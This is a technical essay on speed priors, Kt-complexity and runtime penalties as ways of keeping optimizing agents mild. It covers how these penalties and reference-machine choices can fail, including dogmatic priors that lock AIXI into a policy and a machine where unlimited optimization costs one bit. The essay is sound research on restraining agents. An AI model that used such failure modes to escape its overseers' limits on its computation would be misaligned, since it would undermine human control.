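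So a program's length lowers its weight in two ways. A longer program gets a smaller share of the time in each phase, which pushes it into a later and less probable phase. It is also less likely to be drawn within that phase. Each effect halves the weight for every added bit, so together they divide it by four.

Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(-|p|)/t over all programs p that print x

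Each term is 2 to the power of minus the program's Kt-cost, so the largest term is exactly 2^(-Kt(x)). This is the prior that corresponds to the Kt penalty. The two formulas look alike, but they disagree about A and B:

| Prior | Weight of a program | Program A | Program B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2^(-\|p\|) | 2^(-12) | 2^(-40) | 268 million to 1 for A |
| Schmidhuber's | 2^(-2\|p\|)/t | 2^(-64) | 2^(-90) | 67 million to 1 for A |
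| Kt-based variant | 2^(-\|p\|)/t | 2^(-52) | 2^(-50) | 4 to 1 for B |

Schmidhuber's speed prior favors the trillion-step program, A, almost as heavily as Solomonoff's prior does. It penalizes A's extra runtime by 30 bits, but it also penalizes B's extra length by 56 bits instead of 28, so A's advantage falls only from 28 bits to 26. A designer who wants the agent to doubt slow world-models should not choose this prior just because of its name.

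Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a close relative of the Kt-based variant. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny machine and ran each for at most 1,024 steps. In some of their tasks, the cost of a program is its length plus the length of a prefix-free code for its runtime. The code has to mark its own end, so encoding 1,024 steps takes 17 bits instead of 10. They compared the predictions from these programs with those of language models. Across these tasks and others that weight programs by length alone, 45 of the 46 model configurations that exposed their probabilities were farther from the exact answer than random keystrokes. Nobody had told the models which machine or prior to assume, so this doesn't show that they reason badly. But a designer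 can't assume that a trained model already has such a prior.

### What makes it a speed prior

Schmidhuber's prior has two properties that justify calling it a speed prior. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant has both, and they know of no other distribution that does.

One is a version of the 1/n rule: all the strings that no program can print within T steps have a total probability of at most 1/T. The proof for the variant takes a few lines. Let C be the set of strings that no program prints within T steps, keeping only the shortest ones, so that no string in C is the beginning of another. Every string that is too slow begins with a member of C, so the total probability of C covers them all. That total is

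sum over x in C, and over the programs p that print x, of 2^(-|p|)/t

Each of these programs takes more than T steps, so replacing t with T can only increase the sum, which becomes 1/T times the sum of 2^(-|p|). The machine writes its output from left to right and never revises it, so if one of these programs were the beginning of another, its output would be the beginning of the other's output. The definition of C rules this out, so the programs form a prefix-free set. By Kraft's inequality, their weights 2^(-|p|) sum to at most one, and the total is therefore at most 1/T.

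With T at 2^40, all the strings that take more than about a trillion steps have a combined probability of less than one in a trillion. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so all histories of n bits or more have a combined probability of at most about 1/n. Taken literally, the prior implies with probability 1 that the observations will eventually stop. A predictor can ignore this by comparing only the probabilities of the two possible next bits.

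The rule covers strings that have no fast program at all. It says little about a string that has both a fast program and a slow one, such as the agent's observations when A and B both fit them. The other property deals with this case, but only in the limit. Suppose some program p prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and g(n) is a function that grows faster than f(n). Then the combined weight of all programs that take at least g(n) steps, divided by the weight of the programs that take at most f(n), is no more than

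2^|p| × f(n)/g(n)

and this goes to zero as n grows.

How long a faster program takes to overtake a shorter one depends on the difference in length. Suppose program C needs n² steps to print the first n bits, while program D is 20 bits longer but needs only n steps. Under the Kt-based variant, C's shorter length gives it an advantage of 2^20, while D's speed gains it a factor of n, so D overtakes C after 2^20 bits, or about a million. Under Schmidhuber's prior, C's advantage is 2^40, and D needs about 1.1 trillion bits to catch up. An agent that receives video at five million bits per second would reach these points after a fifth of a second and two and a half days, respectively.

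If a program is always 1,000 times slower than a competing program, it loses a factor of 1,000 in probability, or about ten bits, and this penalty stays the same however much data arrives.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an agent that has been looking for ever shorter descriptions of data drawn from one of these priors. They show that under Solomonoff's prior, the chance of finding a still shorter description falls exponentially with the time since the last success. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, that chance is close to zero from the start, because data whose pattern emerges only after a very long computation are so improbable. An agent with this prior would therefore expect to gain little from searching further. Herrmann and Schmidhuber caution that their proof measures time on a scale that grows faster than any computable function, and that the effect is milder for realistic runtimes.

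### How well the priors predict

A speed prior assigns less probability to slow programs, so it may predict badly when the data come from one. Filan and colleagues gave the first general bounds on these prediction errors. If some program prints a deterministic sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either speed prior makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n bits.

The predictor always chooses the bit with the larger weight. When it is wrong, the true bit had at most half the total weight, so the weight of the observed string falls by at least half. But that weight can't fall below the weight of the program that prints the sequence. The number of errors therefore can't exceed that program's Kt-cost, |p| + log t, for the Kt-based variant, or 2|p| + log t for Schmidhuber's prior.

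Suppose the true program is 40 bits long and needs n² steps to print n bits. Over the first 2^20 bits, the Kt-based predictor makes at most 40 + 40 = 80 errors and Schmidhuber's makes at most 80 + 40 = 120. Solomonoff's would make at most 40, however long the sequence. Doubling the sequence's length raises each speed prior's limit by only two errors.

Most agents face data that are partly random. A camera image contains noise, and paint may or may not peel. Here the standard of comparison is a predictor that knows the true distribution μ, and the distribution has to be one whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. If the informed predictor has an expected loss of L over n predictions, the Kt-based predictor loses at most

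2D + 2√(L × D)

more, where D grows no faster than log n. Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The informed predictor always says heads and makes about 300,000 errors. If D were 100, the Kt-based predictor would make at most about 11,200 more, or 1.1% of all its predictions. The true value of D depends on μ, and the theorem doesn't say how large it is.

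The designer doesn't have to choose a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues contrast this with a 1989 method by Vovk, which is computable in polynomial time but predicts only distributions that can be computed within a polynomial time limit fixed at the start. Kt differs from a hard cap on runtime in a similar way.

The proof for the variant uses a program made of a decoder for μ followed by a codeword that identifies the data. A good code needs about 0.88 bits per toss for the 70% coin, so a million tosses take about 881,000 bits. Each bit halves the weight, and the result is close to the true probability of that sequence. The runtime penalty reduces this weight by only a polynomial factor.

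Under Schmidhuber's prior, each of the 881,000 bits counts twice, so the weight is close to the square of the true probability. The same proof method then gives a bound on D that grows in proportion to n, which is useless. Deterministic sequences don't have this problem because they need no codeword, and counting a fixed program's length twice adds only a fixed number of errors.

As a rough calculation, suppose the prior's weights followed the squares exactly. The odds on heads would be 0.49 to 0.09 instead of 0.7 to 0.3, and the agent would give heads a probability of 84%. It would still guess heads every time, so it would make no extra errors. But an agent that goes ahead with a plan whenever the chance of failure is under 20% would accept one that it thinks has a 16% chance of failure when the real chance is 30%. The weights needn't follow the squares this closely, so the calculation doesn't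 prove that the agent would make this mistake.

Filan and colleagues left the predictive quality of Schmidhuber's prior open in the conference version of their paper. In the longer version, they add the result for deterministic sequences and suspect that the corresponding result for random sequences is false. Schmidhuber had earlier announced good loss bounds, but only for data from distributions that the speed prior dominates, in the sense in which M dominates every computable μ. Later in 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* still reported no such result for random data in general, and neither a proof nor a counterexample seems to have appeared since. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead studies predictors that run for a fixed number of steps. So only the Kt-based variant comes with a guarantee for an agent with noisy sensors.

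## Setting the price of runtime against the price of program length

Suppose program A is 12 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, and program B is 40 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps. Schmidhuber's speed prior and its Kt-based variant both use length and runtime, but they rank these programs differently. The rankings differ only because the two formulas equate one bit of length with different amounts of runtime. Any designer who combines length and runtime has to choose that amount, and can easily do so by accident.

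### How much runtime is worth one bit

The length-to-time ratio is the factor by which runtime must grow to cost as much as one added bit of program. Take a cost of the form

|p| + β log t

where β is the number of bits charged for each doubling of runtime. The ratio is then 2^(1/β). Kt has a β of 1, so one bit costs as much as doubling the runtime. In the form that Filan and colleagues derived, Schmidhuber's prior corresponds to a cost of 2|p| + log t. Halving that cost to |p| + ½ log t doesn't change which program is cheaper, so β is ½, and one bit costs as much as quadrupling the runtime.

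| Cost | Growth in runtime that costs as much as one bit | Program A | Program B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|p\| | none is enough | 12 | 40 | A |
| 2\|p\| + log t (Schmidhuber's prior) | 4 times | 64 | 90 | A |
| \|p\| + log t (Kt) | 2 times | 52 | 50 | B |
| \|p\| + 10 log t | 1.07 times | 412 | 140 | B |
| \|p\| + 10^-9 × t | 1 + 10^9/t times | about 1,112 | about 40 | B |

A is 28 bits shorter than B but takes 2^30 times as long to run. A therefore has the lower charge when the ratio is above 2^(30/28), or about 2.1. Kt uses a ratio of 2, which is just below that threshold, so B has the lower charge under Kt.

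In the last row, the charge is proportional to runtime rather than its logarithm, so one bit of program length does not correspond to a fixed ratio of runtimes. One bit always adds as much to the charge as a billion steps, which is a millionfold increase in runtime for a program that runs for 1,000 steps but only a 0.1% increase for one that runs for a trillion. A linear charge therefore has little effect on the choice between programs with short runtimes but dominates the choice between programs with long ones.

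*exorcizing the speed prior*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that with a ratio of 2, searching for information adds as much to a program's cost as storing it. Suppose a program needs n bits that it doesn't have. Trying every possibility takes about 2^n steps, which adds n bits to the Kt-cost, and writing the bits into the program also adds n. Under Schmidhuber's prior, searching still adds n, but storing the bits adds 2n, so brute force has the lower cost. With a ratio below 2, storing them has the lower cost.

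This comparison assumes that brute force is the only way to search. A comment under the post gives solving a system of linear equations as a counterexample. Brute force takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, while Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes polynomial time with a program of fixed length. A good algorithm can reduce runtime by far more than a factor of two for each bit of program length, and it will beat brute force at almost any ratio if the problem is large enough.

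The ratio of 2 comes from Levin search, where each added bit doubles the number of candidates. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for every search guided only by a score of how well its candidates reproduce the data, including evolutionary methods. The paper also describes a system that works out part of each program without using that score. It avoids the exponential growth, but only by giving up the ability to find some programs.

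For an agent with shortcuts of this kind, each added bit of program length multiplies the search time by less than 2. If the length charge is meant to represent the effort of finding the program, the ratio for that agent should also be below 2. For instance, if search time grows by 40% per bit, the ratio would be 1.4 and β about 2.

### Shorter programs need longer runs

The ratio matters only if there is a choice between short programs and fast ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe that choice with a curve. For each runtime r, it gives K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. At very short runtimes, the shortest program contains x and prints it, so it is about as long as x. As r increases, shorter programs have time to finish, and the curve drops in steps until it reaches K(x). If the curve is still dropping substantially at very long runtimes, x is called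 "logically deep".

Suppose that A and B print the same answer and that a third program, L, stores the answer and prints it. L is 100 bits long and takes 128 steps. If no other programs do better, the curve has three levels:

| Runtime allowed | Shortest program | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2^7 to just under 2^10 steps | L | 100 bits |
| 2^10 to just under 2^40 steps | B | 40 bits |
| 2^40 steps or more | A | 12 bits |

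Going from L to B saves 60 bits and takes three more doublings of runtime, so it saves 20 bits per doubling. Going from B to A saves only 0.93 bits per doubling. A designer who charges β bits per doubling therefore gets A if β is below 0.93, B if it is between 0.93 and 20, and L if it is above 20.

With a linear charge, B has the lowest total at any price between about 2.5 × 10^-11 and 0.067 bits per step. The top of that range is more than a billion times the bottom, so the designer has a lot of room for error in this example. But the simplest choice, one bit per step, is above that range, and it gives L a total charge of 228 bits and B a total of 1,064. If the price per step is high enough, the program with the lowest charge is always a stored answer, which is fast only because someone or something computed the answer earlier.

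The real curve for a task may have any number of drops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite a theorem that for every permissible shape there are strings whose curves come close to it. A designer who has seen the curve for runs of up to a second can't rule out a much shorter program that takes a day.

They also computed such curves by brute force on three very simple kinds of computer. On one of them, a minimal programming language, they ran about 2.3 billion programs for up to 100,000 steps each. The speed prior's bias against long runtimes was less pronounced in these experiments than in their theory. One would expect this from a logarithmic penalty, which is only 16.6 bits larger for 100,000 steps than for a single step. The bias was weakest on a machine called Rule 110, which has no programs with very short runtimes. The difference between two programs' logarithmic penalties depends on the ratio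 of their runtimes, so it tends to be small when every program is slow.

### A thousandfold increase for ten bits

A penalty on the logarithm of runtime does very little to restrain an agent that already uses a lot of computation. Multiplying the runtime by 1,000 adds about ten bits to the penalty, whether the agent goes from one second to 17 minutes or from one year to 1,000 years.

Even a run of 10^26 steps, which would take about three billion years at a billion steps per second, adds only 86 bits to the charge. Eleven characters of code, at eight bits each, would add 88.

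A runtime penalty restrains an agent according to how much the next step adds to the penalty compared with what the agent gains from that step. Under a penalty of λ log t, an agent that has already taken t steps adds about 1.44 × λ/t by taking one more, so the added penalty shrinks as the agent continues.

As an illustration, suppose that a task is worth V and that the chance of failure after t steps is 1/t. The expected value is V(1 − 1/t), and one more step adds about V/t² to it. With a logarithmic penalty, the agent should stop when V/t² has fallen to λ/(t ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.693. This gives

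t = V ln 2 / λ

With a linear penalty of c per step, it should stop when V/t² has fallen to c, which gives

t = √(V/c)

The table sets λ to 0.000693 and c to 10^-6 so that both agents take 1,000 steps when the task is worth 1.

| Value of the task | Steps, log penalty | Total charge | Steps, linear penalty | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10^6 | 10^9 | 0.02 | 10^6 | 1 |
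| 10^12 | 10^15 | 0.03 | 10^9 | 1,000 |

When the stakes rise a millionfold, the agent with the logarithmic penalty computes a million times as much, and the other computes a thousand times as much. The first agent continues until the expected loss from failure falls to 0.001, however much the task is worth, while the second accepts a larger expected loss when the task is worth more.

A designer can cap the utility so that V never exceeds 1, but setting the penalty too low increases computation in the same way as raising V. If λ is a thousand times too low, the agent computes a thousand times too much, whereas the same error in c makes it compute about 32 times too much. A steeper charge makes computation even less sensitive to V and to errors in the penalty. With a charge on the square of the runtime, a millionfold increase in V increases computation only a hundredfold.

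These figures depend on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose every doubling of the computation instead adds a fixed amount g to the agent's utility. A logarithmic penalty also subtracts a fixed amount λ per doubling, so the agent shouldn't compute at all if λ is greater than g, and should never stop if λ is less than g. With g = 0.05, the agent does nothing at λ = 0.051 and never stops at λ = 0.049. No value of λ produces a moderate amount of work, but a linear penalty does, because the agent stops at t = g/(c ln 2). With g = 0.05 and c = 10^-8, that is about 7 million steps, and doubling c halves it.

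Language-model agents show returns of roughly this kind. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots agents' success rate on computer-security tasks against the logarithm of the tokens they use, and the rate rises steadily. In a test with simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that performance grew in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or 3.3 doublings, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

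On other tasks, scores level off as the token budget grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of problems. Scores in research-level mathematics kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, but on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. In one of their two setups, the model learned whether each answer was correct and the run ended at the first success, so extra tokens could not lower the score. An agent that has to judge its own answers may gain less from extra tokens.

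A success rate can't exceed 100%, so every such curve must flatten eventually. In practice, "no limit" means that an agent with a low λ computes until the gain per doubling falls below λ. That might be acceptable for a mathematics problem, but the penalty was supposed to prevent an agent from continuing to look for slightly better ways to guarantee a pink car.

### Why charge for time at all

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) give a different reason to charge for time, which concerns what an agent learns. They consider tasks with a reliable way to check an answer, such as proving a theorem. An agent with unlimited time can solve any such task that has a solution, because it can try every possible answer. Training therefore can't improve its success rate and only makes the search faster. In chess, for example, searching through all possible moves would eventually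 find the best one without any training.

Achille and Soatto show that each bit of relevant information from the training data can at best halve the search time. Suppose an untrained agent would need 2^60 steps for a task. With a budget of 2^20 steps, it must have learned at least 40 bits about the solution. With a budget of 2^40 steps, 20 bits are enough, and with 2^60 it needs none. In this last case, which they call the "savant" regime, the agent gets a perfect score without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

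To keep agents out of this regime, they suggest the reward

R − λ log τ

where R is the reward for the task and τ is a measure they call proper time. It is the number of steps in a run divided by the probability of that run. The division removes the benefit of lucky guesses. Say an agent has to find a 40-bit password. It can try all 2^40 possibilities, or it can guess the first 20 bits at random and try only the 2^20 ways to complete them. The second method is a million times shorter, but its chance of success is one in a million, so τ is 2^40 for both.

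The logarithm of τ is log t plus the number of bits needed to specify the run, so a charge on log τ is a Kt-cost with the agent's own probabilities in place of program length. Its length-to-time ratio is again 2. The logarithm is also suitable because, if the search time halves for every bit learned, a charge on log τ is equivalent, up to a constant, to a reward of λ for each bit.

A length charge on everything an agent has learned penalizes the same information that a time charge rewards. Under Kt, a learned bit that halves the search time adds as much to the total charge as it removes. Under Schmidhuber's formula, it adds twice as much as it removes, so an agent facing one task would do better to search without learning. Learning is worthwhile if the ratio is below 2, if the agent can use the same bits for many tasks, or if the designer doesn't count them as part of the program.

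For deciding when to stop, Achille and Soatto switch to a linear charge. When the reward can take many values, the agent usually doesn't know the highest one it could reach, so it can't simply search until it gets there. They subtract λ for every token from the best reward found so far and use a rule due to Weitzman. For each further attempt, the agent works out a reservation value z, defined by

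expected amount by which the attempt's reward exceeds z = charge for the attempt

It makes the attempt with the highest z, and stops once its best result so far is at least as good as every remaining z.

In the pink car example, the agent has a plan with a 0.999 chance of success and could plan a second coat that would raise this to 0.9999. If the penalty for the extra planning is 0.001, the reservation value of that planning is 0.9999 − 0.001 = 0.9989. This is less than the 0.999 the agent already has, so it stops after one coat. With a penalty of 0.0005, the reservation value would be 0.9994, and the agent would plan the second coat.

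The rule requires a forecast of what each attempt will yield, and it is provably optimal only if the outcomes of the attempts are independent. It also requires a fixed charge for each attempt, which a logarithmic charge on runtime doesn't provide. Another 1,000 steps add one bit to the charge for an agent that has taken 1,000, but only 0.0014 bits for an agent that has taken a million. The charge for another attempt therefore falls the longer the agent works, which weakens its incentive to stop when it should.

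### When a linear charge blocks useful work

A linear charge can block long computations that are worth doing. In AISI's tests, about 8% of the security tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. The charge is the same for useful work as for an equal number of tokens of pointless checking, so one that stops an agent at 5 million tokens would block all of these successes.

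*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes an example of setting the price of runtime too high. A language model with about a billion parameters was trained on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. On a set of school mathematics problems, its average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The model's average reward per problem still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 afterwards. The longer answers would have earned more only at a price below about 0.0037 per token. The paper includes this result as a baseline for its own method of shortening the model's reasoning. It gives figures for only one price, so it doesn't show that every linear charge does this much damage.

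On an easier set of problems, training also shortened responses, from 41.3 tokens to 17.7, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9%. The lost accuracy outweighed the savings from shorter responses, so the average reward fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. Training seems to have taught the model to be brief in general rather than to weigh the value of more reasoning case by case.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that just adding a length penalty to the reward often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. One remedy is to use a smaller λ for hard problems, as *Apriel-Reasoner* does. If λ shrinks in proportion to the model's success rate, a correct answer to a problem the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the full penalty. An answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing always gets the full penalty, because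 otherwise the model might learn to run to the maximum length on hard problems.

The range of task sizes makes any single price hard to set. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. From a minute to a week, the number of tokens therefore grows about a millionfold, while a 40-hour week contains only 2,400 minutes. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a task is worth as much as the human time it saves, and that the designer sets the charge for a one-minute task at a tenth of its value:

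| Charge based on | Growth in the charge from a minute to a week | Charge for the week-long task, as a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000,000 times | about 4,200% |
| Square root of tokens | 1,000 times | about 4% |
| Logarithm of tokens | 3 times | about 0.01% |

The agent would refuse the week-long task under the linear charge and would have almost no reason to save computation under the logarithmic one. The square root works best here, but only because of the assumed values. A designer who can estimate how long each task should take could instead keep the linear charge and set its price separately for each task.

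## Choosing the reference machine

A program's length and runtime depend on the machine that runs it. Program A's 12 bits and 2^40 steps, and program B's 40 bits and 2^10 steps, could all be different on another machine. The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem, which limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can change from one machine to another. That limit is good enough for most of the theory, but it is much less reassuring for a penalty, since B's Kt-cost is only two bits below A's and changing the machine could reverse their order.

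### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines, and suppose that some string v makes U behave like V, so that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. The string v is a translating program, such as an interpreter for V's language written in U's. Then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

Müller gives the proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V, so |p| = K_V(x). On U, the program vp also prints x, and its length is |v| + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that.

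If another string w makes V behave like U, the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |w|. Neither v nor w depends on x, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most the larger of |v| and |w| for every x.

The machine also has to detect where the translating program v ends. *Kolmogorov Complexity*, an introductory article, puts |v| zeros and a one in front of v, which makes the constant 2|v| + 1. A 1,000-bit translating program then adds 2,001 bits.

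Some universal machines are unsuitable as the reference machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that accepts another machine's program only as a row of ones, where the number of ones is the program's position in a list. A 20-bit program can then take up more than a million bits. A designer should check that the reference machine can run other machines' programs unchanged after a fixed prefix.

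### The same theorem for Kt

Kt also depends on how fast U can imitate V. Suppose p prints x on V in t steps, and U needs at most c × t steps to run vp. The Kt-cost of vp on U is then at most |v| + |p| + log c + log t, so

Kt_U(x) ≤ Kt_V(x) + |v| + log c

A constant slowdown therefore adds a constant, and even a thousandfold slowdown adds only ten bits.

However, a constant slowdown is not guaranteed. Lu and Oliveira require only that the reference machine can imitate t steps of any other machine with a constant number of extra bits and at most c × t × log t steps. The log t factor adds log log t to the Kt-cost, which is 5.3 bits for a program that runs for 2^40 steps. Levin proved a version of the optimal-search theorem without this factor for machines designed by Kolmogorov and Uspensky, which make one small local change at each step. According to *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*,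 the search on these machines takes at most a constant factor longer than any other algorithm for the same problem.

If U takes t^k steps to simulate t steps of V, the runtime term becomes k log t. The difference between Kt_U and Kt_V then grows with the runtime, and the best general bound is that Kt_U is at most k times Kt_V plus a constant. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that complexity measures with limits on time and memory lack the universal properties of K. Many papers therefore fix a suitable machine at the start. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, choose a "time-efficient" one.

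The table gives the Kt-costs of A and B on six machines. It leaves out the length of the translating program, which is the same for both.

| Steps on the new machine | Program A | Program B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 52 | 50 | B |
| 1,000 × t | 62 | 60 | B |
| t × log t | 57.3 | 53.3 | B |
| t² | 92 | 60 | B |
| √t | 32 | 45 | A |
| t + 2^20 | 52 | 60 | A |

Using a machine that takes t² steps where the original takes t has the same effect as charging two bits, rather than one, for each doubling of the original runtime. Adding one bit to the program then raises the charge as much as multiplying the original runtime by √2, or about 1.4, even if the designer chose a length-to-time ratio of 2. On a machine that takes √t steps, adding one bit raises the charge as much as quadrupling the original runtime, as it does under Schmidhuber's speed prior.

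Real machines slow some programs down more than others. A Turing machine with a single tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a text of n letters reads the same backwards, because it has to keep moving between the two ends. An ordinary computer needs on the order of n. For a million letters, the difference is about 20 bits of Kt-cost. But a program that only has to read the text once from left to right needs on the order of n steps on either machine, so changing the machine can reverse which of two programs has the higher Kt-cost, even if both do the same work as before.

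### How large the constants are

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of the constant for K. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin objected that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only tens of bits are acceptable. Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters written for early home computers.

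Even 10^26 steps add only 86 bits to a Kt-cost, so switching between two ordinary programming languages could change the Kt-cost by more than the runtime term of any computation an agent is likely to perform.

When a prior is based on complexity, the constant separating two machines appears in the exponent. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the weights they give to the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 when c is 100.

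Much of this cancels when an agent compares two plans. If every program needs the same interpreter, the interpreter adds the same number of bits to each and doesn't change their ranking by length. The ranking can change when a machine shortens some programs more than others. Suppose x is g bits simpler than y on V. On U, the complexity of x may be higher by as much as |v| and that of y lower by as much as |w|, so the theorem guarantees that x is still simpler only if g is greater than |v| + |w|. With two 10,000-bit interpreters, g must be more than 20,000 bits.

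Far smaller changes can matter in practice. Suppose a machine has a built-in instruction that does part of A's work and shortens A by ten bits. A's Kt-cost falls to 2 + 40 = 42 while B's stays at 50, so A, the trillion-step search, now has the lower Kt-cost.

Müller gives an extreme example in which s is a string of a million random bits and U_nice is an ordinary machine. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and treats any program that begins with 1 as U_nice would treat the rest of it. The complexity of s falls from about a million bits on U_nice to one bit on U_bad. Every U_nice program still runs on U_bad with one extra bit, so U_bad is also universal and the invariance theorem still applies to it.

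The same trick works with a planner in place of s. Suppose a program that begins with 0 tries every plan and carries out the one with the highest expected utility, and a program that begins with 1 runs normally. Specifying a "maximize" policy now takes one bit, while a 1,000-bit mild policy takes 1,001. If the machine counts each step of the planner, runtime still adds to the Kt-cost. If it counts the whole search as one step, the Kt-cost of unlimited optimization is 1 + log 1 = 1 bit.

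A designer could come fairly close to this machine by accident, by choosing a programming language with a good optimization library. Requiring each step to do only a small, fixed amount of work rules out the worst version. Programs that call the library would still be short, though, and the charge on runtime has to outweigh that advantage. Under Kt, that charge grows only logarithmically with runtime.

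### Bad universal priors

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of reference machine. Under Solomonoff's prior, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the data eventually outweigh the initial weights. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the data that would correct its initial weights.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study this problem in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a very general agent. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, updates it on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They prove that for almost any behavior one might name, some reference machine makes AIXI behave that way. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, with later ones discounted, and the construction goes as follows:

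1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "keep adding coats of paint". Choose a small number ε, and let ξ be the agent's predictions under an ordinary universal prior.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
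3. Define a new prior as ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.
4. Let the agent follow π. The two parts make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
5. Compare the agent's options. If it leaves π, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, for a total of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it stays, it expects whatever π would earn under ξ. So it stays whenever that is more than ε.

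With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that leaving π leads to hell. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.3 from painting forever and, under the ordinary prior, would expect 0.9 from stopping. Under the new prior, it expects less than 0.01 from stopping, so it keeps painting. It never learns that stopping doesn't lead to hell, because it would have to stop to find out.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the task is to predict bits, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI also gets a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

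The machine behind this prior is not especially strange by the standards of the invariance theorem. It can simulate the ordinary machine with about log(1/ε) extra bits, or seven bits for an ε of 0.01. The ordinary machine can simulate it with roughly as many extra bits as the length of a program for π, plus some overhead. A dogmatic machine with a simple π could therefore meet a requirement that the reference machine and some trusted machine have short translating programs for each other. Leike and Hutter add that the designer would still have to choose the trusted machine.

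They also construct an indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m actions. Each program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one for each of those actions, and flips the action if its bit is 1. All 2^m combinations of bits are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to recognize as unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

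The result has exceptions. A threat about the future can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. In some environments where no mistake is permanent, a sufficiently patient agent learns to act well whatever its prior. Forcing the agent to explore also helps, but the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so this is a poor remedy for someone who wants a mild agent.

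Charging for runtime probably doesn't help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof that pairs each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from π. To detect a departure, the copy only has to compute π alongside the original environment, so it is hardly slower than the original if π is quick to compute.

In principle, a designer could enforce mildness with the dogmatic prior by choosing "paint one coat and stop" as π, but they would need a program for that policy, and they could simply run that program instead. The agent would also abandon the policy as soon as it expected less than ε from it.

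### A theorem that depends on the machine

Choosing another machine can even change the answer to a mathematical question. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops, and no ordinary algorithm can solve it. Call a string random if its complexity is at least its length, and suppose an algorithm could instantly look up whether any given string is random. Whether it could then solve the halting problem in polynomial time can depend on the machine used to define complexity.

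Earlier work found a universal machine for which the answer is yes. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) constructs one for which the answer is no, which settles a question posed by the complexity theorist Eric Allender. Both results use plain complexity, which doesn't require programs to be prefix-free.

If a program begins with d zeros, Milovanov's machine runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine, so each string's complexity is at most d bits higher than on the ordinary machine. If the program begins with a 1, Milovanov's machine passes the rest to a specially designed function G, which can give chosen strings short programs.

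G makes every polynomial-time algorithm fail at counting the strings whose complexity is at most m. This is enough because an algorithm that could solve the halting problem could also do the counting. It could test whether there are at least k such strings by determining whether a search for k of them halts, then find the exact number by binary search, using about m tests. Milovanov takes each polynomial-time algorithm in turn and uses G to create enough new simple strings, at some value of m, to make the algorithm's count wrong.

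The time limit is essential because, without it, an earlier theorem by Kummer gives a way, for every universal machine, to solve the halting problem from that machine's random strings. A designer who charges for runtime should therefore be careful about applying theorems proved for one machine to another.

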